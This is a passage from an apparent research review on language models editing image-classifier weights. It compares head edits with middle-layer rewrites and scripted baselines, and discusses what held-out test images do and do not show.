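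The gains did not extend reliably to three language models with downloadable weights. One of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was already about as good as Astra and Opus on standard classifiers, averaging 0.67 over the eight settings it attempted. Edit-Ready Training raised its average by only 0.03, which was not statistically significant. The training also has to happen before anyone needs the edit, so it doesn't help a user who has only a finished classifier.

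### Whether a script could do the same work

If most edits follow one simple pattern, a short program might be able to make them. Ropinski and Kranz used six such programs to choose which training methods to compare. On standard ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-100, the programs averaged a net score of 0.36 to 0.38, far below Astra's 0.64 and Opus's 0.68.

On Waterbirds, the language models had little or no advantage over the programs. On standard classifiers, the programs averaged 0.36 to 0.39 and the language models 0.40 and 0.41. After Edit-Ready Training that included the tested species, the programs averaged 0.76, Astra 0.57 and Opus 0.72. These are rough comparisons between different sets of networks, and two of the six programs used the same rules as the practice edits. They still suggest that a fixed rule can be enough to make the edit once training has prepared the features.

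Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, found that fixed procedures had a larger advantage in repairing damaged networks. Random bit errors reduced a vision transformer's accuracy from 97.5% to 16.5%. A procedure that looks for abnormally large weights restored it to 81.5%, while a language model with 27 billion parameters restored it to 64.9% on average. Yao did not test Astra or Opus, and an abnormally large weight is much easier for a program to find than the features of a bird species.

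### Editing the head and rewriting a middle layer

Santurkar and colleagues' rank-one edit changes features that many classes share, whereas Opus's edits to the head change the scores of only two classes.

Suppose a classifier mistakes snowy buses for snowploughs, and an edit to its head uses a snow feature to raise the "bus" score and lower the "snowplough" score. An image of a snowy scooter starts with scores of 5 for "snowplough", 4 for "scooter" and 2 for "bus". If the edit shifts both scores by 1.5, the classifier correctly predicts "scooter", which scores 4 against 3.5 for each of the others. If it shifts them by 2.5, the classifier predicts "bus", which scores 4.5. Lowering the "snowplough" score can therefore correct errors on other snowy vehicles, but raising the "bus" score can cause the classifier to mistake them for buses.

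Acting on only two classes is an advantage when relabelling a species. The net score also doesn't count improvements to other classes, so the editors had no reason to look for changes that improve them.

Edits to the head also have a mathematical limit. Yao proves that when the earlier layers stay fixed, an edit to a linear layer can produce the desired scores exactly only if those scores are a linear function of the layer's inputs. For example, if images with features (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong to one class and images with (0, 1) and (1, 0) belong to the other, no straight line separates the classes, so no edit to a two-class head can classify all four correctly. In other cases, a head can classify images correctly without matching the desired scores, because the right class only needs to score highest.

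Language models can also edit middle layers when the task and tools are suited to it. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had Opus write programs that change a network's weights so that it handles corrupted images better. One program, for a small vision transformer, measures how noise shifts the vectors of image patches. It then finds feedforward units that are almost inactive on clean images and rewrites two of them in each of three blocks. The rewritten units activate when a vector moves in the noise direction, and subtract the shift.

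The resulting weight changes gave almost no benefit when copied to transformers that the researchers had trained separately. Rerunning the programs so that they measured each new transformer gave, on average, 83% to 110% of the original gain.

Opus had much more information in this study than in WeightLab. It could run code, it usually had 64 labelled corrupted images and 64 clean ones, and it could check eight candidate edits against thousands of other labelled images. Its preference for the head in WeightLab may therefore be partly due to the limits of that interface.

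### What the held-out images test

Success on held-out images shows that the edits work beyond the support images. But the held-out images come from the same datasets, usually with the same kinds of camera, background and image processing. For relabelling, this test is similar to testing a restyling edit on new images of its target class.

In the sketch task on PACS, the eight support images are sketches of the class to be corrected, and the classifier's training data also included sketches of that class, so the task does not test distribution shift. A high score shows that examples of a familiar drawing style can correct other errors in the same style. It does not show that an edit made from photographs would work on sketches, or that correcting sketches of one animal would help with sketches of another.

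In *WeightCode*'s ImageNet tests, four programs for a ResNet-18 raised accuracy on noisy or low-contrast images by 8.84 to 17.62 points, counting any change in accuracy on clean images. However, the labelled examples had the same corruption as the test images, so the programs were correcting a known shift. The study does not test whether a relabelled bird species would keep its new class in a noisy photograph.

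Ropinski and Kranz plan to release the support images, the submitted weight changes and the scores. Other researchers could then corrupt the held-out images and run both the edited and unedited classifiers on them.
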